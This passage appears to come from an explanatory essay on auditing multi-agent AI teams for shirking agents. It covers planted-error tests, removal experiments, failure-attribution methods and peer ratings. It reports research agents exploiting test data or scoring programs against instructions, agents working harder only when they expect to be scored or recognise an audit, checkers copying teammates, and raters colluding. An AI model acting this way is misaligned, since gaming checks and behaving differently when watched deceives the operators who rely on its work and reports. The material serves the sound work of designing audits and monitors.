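The faulty calculator also suggests a more direct test. An auditor can plant known mistakes in the work that reaches a checker and count how many it catches. In the team of four, a careful checker catches half of the solver's mistakes. If the planted mistakes are about as hard to catch as the solver's and its misses are independent, it will miss all of ten planted mistakes with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%. A checker that approves everything will miss all ten, so ten are enough to distinguish the two. The result doesn't depend on whether a teammate would have caught the same mistakes. The auditor must remove the planted mistakes before the work reaches a customer.

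An audit should plant mistakes in the kind of work the agent normally does. Adeniji and colleagues repeated their experiment with chemistry questions that required the models to look up molecular energies and then calculate with them. Three of the models had redone between 41% and 70% of the faulty calculations on the maths problems, but no model redid any on the chemistry questions. Across the five models tested on both tasks, the share of cases in which a model used the calculator's wrong result rose from 10.8% to 63.1%. The sizes of the planted errors also differed between the tasks, so the exact increase isn't meaningful, but an agent that appears to check easy sums carefully may not do the same with harder ones.

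The models were even more likely to accept a wrong energy when they had looked it up, and used the wrong value in 681 of 702 cases. Adeniji and colleagues explain that a model has nothing to compare such a number with, but the models could have repeated the lookup. Each lookup had an independent 15% chance of being faulty, so a second one would usually have exposed the error, yet models repeated a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718 cases.

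An auditor needs to plant errors at fixed points rather than at random in every tool call. Struggling agents tend to make more calls and therefore meet more planted errors, which makes the errors look more harmful than they are. For one model in the maths experiment, runs with an error scored about 26 points lower than runs without one. The gap was 8.4 points when runs were compared only by whether the first call was faulty.

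### Solo runs and false approvals

If an agent's tool records show that it does less of the same task in the team than alone, it is loafing. If it does little in both settings, it may be too weak for the role or lazy. Testing the agent with firmer instructions, or testing a version from before team training, can help to tell which.

A fault in the service that runs a model can also lower its solo score. On the chemistry questions without planted errors, the open model gpt-oss-20b scored 97% on the runs that the server handled correctly, but it would have scored 52% if every interrupted run had counted as a failure. The server had failed to recognise many of the model's tool calls and returned them as ordinary text. An operator who saw only the 52% might have replaced a capable agent.

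With solo runs, an auditor can also catch a checker that reads answers when alone but copies its teammate when they work together. Removing agents can't reveal this. The auditor collects wrong answers that the second checker rejects when it works alone, then replays the second checker's turn with a false approval from the first checker already in the record. If the second checker now approves these answers, it is following its teammate. Its tool records may show whether it did the work before deferring or skipped it.

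### How many runs a removal takes

Removing an agent shows how much it adds, but small contributions take many runs to detect. Suppose the full team succeeds 80% of the time, and the auditor wants to know whether it would succeed 75% of the time without one agent. The usual standard is a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the power). The number of runs needed with the agent, and again without it, is about

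$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. With $p_1=0.8$ and $p_2=0.75$,

$$n=\frac{7.84\times0.3475}{0.0025}\approx1{,}090.$$

The squared difference in the denominator makes small contributions very expensive to find.

| Success rate without the agent | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|
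| 60% | About 80 |
| 70% | About 290 |
| 75% | About 1,090 |
| 79% | About 25,600 |

It therefore makes sense to remove groups before individuals. In the team of four, removing both checkers lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%, which takes only about 80 runs per condition to detect. Removing either checker alone doesn't change the success rate, so more runs would not reveal an effect. If removing a large group makes no difference, the auditor can usually skip testing its members separately, though the effects of a helpful agent and a harmful one may cancel out. In a team of 20, testing the full team and each single removal at 1,090 runs per condition would take 22,890 runs, and testing all 190 pairs would take another 207,100.

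An agent may be contributing even if an audit detects no drop in the team's success rate without it. A test with 80% power to detect a five-percentage-point contribution will miss it one time in five. If all 20 agents in a team each add five points, about four will look idle. The auditor should therefore report a range for each agent's contribution. If the team succeeds in 80% of 1,090 runs with an agent and 80% of 1,090 runs without it, the agent's contribution is probably between −3.4 and 3.4 points.

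An agent's contribution can be negative. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, cites a study of about 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than having no plan. An auditor who tested only for a drop in the score when the planner was removed would record such a planner as having no effect.

An auditor can reduce the number of runs needed by running the same tasks with and without the agent. If removing the agent makes an extra 5% of tasks fail and changes nothing else, about 160 tasks are enough when the auditor runs each one both ways. But that assumes the team gives the same result whenever it repeats a task, and shared services often don't. Adeniji and colleagues ran 432 questions twice through gpt-oss-20b with its randomness set to zero, and 8% of the answers changed between right and wrong. With that much extra noise, the auditor would need about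 400 tasks. Only 1% of the answers changed for another model, so measuring the noise first would help the auditor decide how many runs to do.

Removing an agent and measuring how the team performs without it can reveal contributions that the record misses. An agent may help its teammates through a shared file or database that nobody logs, and Du and Chen acknowledge that an auditor can't see this kind of influence from the record alone. The agent would look idle in the log, but the team would do worse without it.

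### Finding the agent at fault

Removal gives an average over many runs. To find out what went wrong in a single run, an auditor has to read its record or replay part of it, and researchers have tried to automate this with language models. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts identified the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The paper's best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

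Later methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, which traces how an error passes from agent to agent, picks up to four candidate steps, and has a model judge whether correcting each would have made the run succeed. The table shows the percentage of failures for which EMFA and some alternatives gave the right answer. One part of the benchmark uses a single system that people designed, and the other uses teams that a program assembled.

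| | Designed system: agent | Designed system: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Language model reading the whole log | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

*ASCon* (2026) identifies the right agent 81.6% of the time and the right step 63.9% of the time, but on a different benchmark. Naming the right agent is much easier than finding the right step, and can happen by luck or for a bad reason. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a language model that read whole logs of the designed system named the right agent 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9% of the time, so an operator who acted on its explanations would often repair the wrong thing.

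Better records help an audit trace a failure to the right agent and step. Chen and colleagues' most successful method without replay identified the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. It had the correct answers to the tasks and the complete record, including what each agent had read. When it had only what the agents had written, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Adding replay to the complete record raised step accuracy to 33.3% and hardly changed agent accuracy, a modest gain for the work of building an environment that can replay runs. A replay is also trustworthy only if it restores or redraws everything that affects what happens next, as *The Trace Is the State* requires.

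The experts' labels are open to dispute. Three experts independently labeled 289 runs for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and they disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code. Some of an automated method's apparent errors may therefore be defensible answers.

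Omissions are especially hard to locate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines single agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. Most failed runs ended with the agent giving up while success was still possible. Replay could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. For the others, the benchmark's labels mark the step where the agent gave up, usually at the end. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading anything, matched the label for 96% of failures on one set of shop tasks.

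Even a perfect score on Who&When wouldn't show that a method can find idle agents. The benchmark contains only failed runs, and methods are scored on finding a mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. A planner whose blank output never affects the result makes no such mistake, and a checker that doesn't read the work it is meant to check will go unnoticed as long as the solver is right.

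### How often an accusation is right

Suppose an auditor has a test that flags 90% of shirkers and 10% of honest agents, and uses it on a team of 20 with one shirker. On average it flags 0.9 shirkers and $19\times0.1=1.9$ honest agents. The chance that a flagged agent is the shirker is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+1.9}\approx0.32,$$

so about two accusations out of three are false. The test is much more useful for clearing agents, because an agent that it doesn't flag is honest 99.4% of the time.

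Real detectors face the same problem. Naagarajan and Streif built one that compares a model's internal activity during a run with its activity during successful runs. It identified failed runs better than transcript length did. When they allowed it to flag 10% of successful runs, a quarter of its alerts were correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% were correct if 1% failed. They recommend using it to decide which runs a person should review first. A language model asked to judge whether each run had succeeded could not replace the detector, because it called 99% of the runs failures.

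If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the agent, the chance that the agent is the shirker rises from 32% to 81%. To be independent, the tests have to fail for different reasons. An honest backup checker will look idle every time the auditor removes it from a team whose other checker is reliable, so repeating the removal gives no new evidence. Planting errors in the work it checks would clear it, because it would catch them.

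All these figures depend on how common shirking is. With five shirkers among the 20 agents, a single flag would be right 75% of the time. An operator can't learn the rate for a particular deployed team from benchmarks or laboratory games, so they should recalculate the figures for several plausible rates before removing an agent.

### Peer ratings and the cost of vigilance

An operator might ask agents to rate each other, because teammates see more of one another's work than an auditor who reads a sample of runs. A cooking game studied by Heo and colleagues gives some idea of what teammates notice. Over 720 episodes, they compared healthy teams of four with teams in which a hidden instruction made one player misbehave. At least one teammate directed a correction at the misbehaving player in 88% to 97% of episodes, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

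Those figures aren't accuracy rates, because players in healthy teams sometimes correct one another too. The bad players worked normally most of the time, so the experiment doesn't test whether teammates notice idleness. An idle player might be easier to spot because nothing leaves its station, or harder because nothing goes visibly wrong.

Naming the bad player often didn't help. When one player carried ingredients to distant tables, teammates corrected it in 97% of episodes, but only 31% of episodes had a message that also described what was wrong. In 64 of these 90 episodes, teammates repeated the same request without adding information. Output hardly recovered. The player's behaviour was fixed, so the team could recover only by reorganising around it, which required knowing what the problem was.

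Heo and colleagues then told the players to watch for whoever was causing a breakdown and to correct that player directly. The table shows the average number of soups a team served with the ordinary instructions and with these.

| What the planted player does | Ordinary instructions | Vigilant instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No planted player | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Announces one task and does another | 6.7 | 6.5 |
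| Takes over teammates' tasks | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Carries ingredients to distant tables | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Vigilance helped with two kinds of misbehaviour, but it cut the output of healthy teams by 37.5%. Players treated ordinary delays as someone's fault, and every complaint interrupted both the player who made it and the player who received it. Suppose a fraction $q$ of teams contains a player who carries ingredients away and the rest are healthy. Vigilance adds 2.1 soups in each bad team and loses 3.0 in each healthy one, so it raises average output only if $2.1q>3.0(1-q)$, which means more than 59% of teams must be bad.

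A separate monitor can avoid some of this overhead because the workers don't have to watch each other. Siow and colleagues tested one that follows a research agent's record and sends feedback only when it has enough evidence of a violation. Across 60 runs, this lowered the average number of violations left at the end from 14.9 to 9.4. The monitor can still add time because it can hold a run open until it has reviewed the final steps. Ratings that agents give after a task would also avoid interruptions.

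Peer ratings also have weaknesses. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, and an agent can shirk its rating duty by giving everyone full marks. If the ratings affect rewards, agents may also gain by marking down a rival or agreeing to rate each other highly. An operator can test the raters by adding two agents to the team, one known to be idle and the other an honest backup whose work rarely shows. Raters that can't tell the two apart are probably judging how busy an agent looks.

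### Agents that work only when assessed

An auditor can test whether an agent works harder when others can identify its contribution, as people did in the shouting experiments. As in the invoice test, the auditor can vary the instructions, telling the agent in some runs that it will get an individual score and in others that there will be only a team score.

If the agent does more of its required work when it expects an individual score, it could have done that work without the score, so it was shirking. The auditor should count planted errors caught as well as tool calls, because an agent that expects an assessment might make extra calls for show. If the agent does equally little under both instructions, it may be lazy or too weak, or it may not believe the instructions about scoring.

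An agent might also recognise the whole exercise as an audit and work hard throughout, regardless of its instructions. Comparing the audit with ordinary work can reveal this. If a checker opens the file in 95% of audited runs but only 60% of ordinary runs with similar tasks, a few dozen runs of each kind will usually show the difference. The operator therefore has to keep tool records all the time, not just during audits.

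It also helps to leave the agent free to misbehave. Siow and colleagues told their research agents to finish within 24 hours but let them run for up to 48. On some tasks, they also left test files accessible after telling the agents not to use them to develop their methods. On tasks with an automatic score, 48.3% of runs exploited the test data or the scoring program. Strict enforcement would have prevented some of these violations, so the researchers wouldn't have learned that the agents would commit them. An operator can similarly let a checker submit a verdict without opening the file, and secretly record whether it opened the file.

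None of this works if the agent can tell which runs are audited. Drawing the audited runs at random from ordinary work and examining them afterwards is safer, because nothing distinguishes them while the agent is working. Suppose the operator audits one run in ten with the test that flags 90% of shirkers and 10% of honest agents, and each flag carries a penalty $F$. A shirker then loses $0.1\times0.9F=0.09F$ per run on average and an honest agent loses $0.01F$. If skipping the work saves the agent 1, doing the work is better only when $0.08F>1$, so the penalty must exceed 12.5 times what the agent saves.
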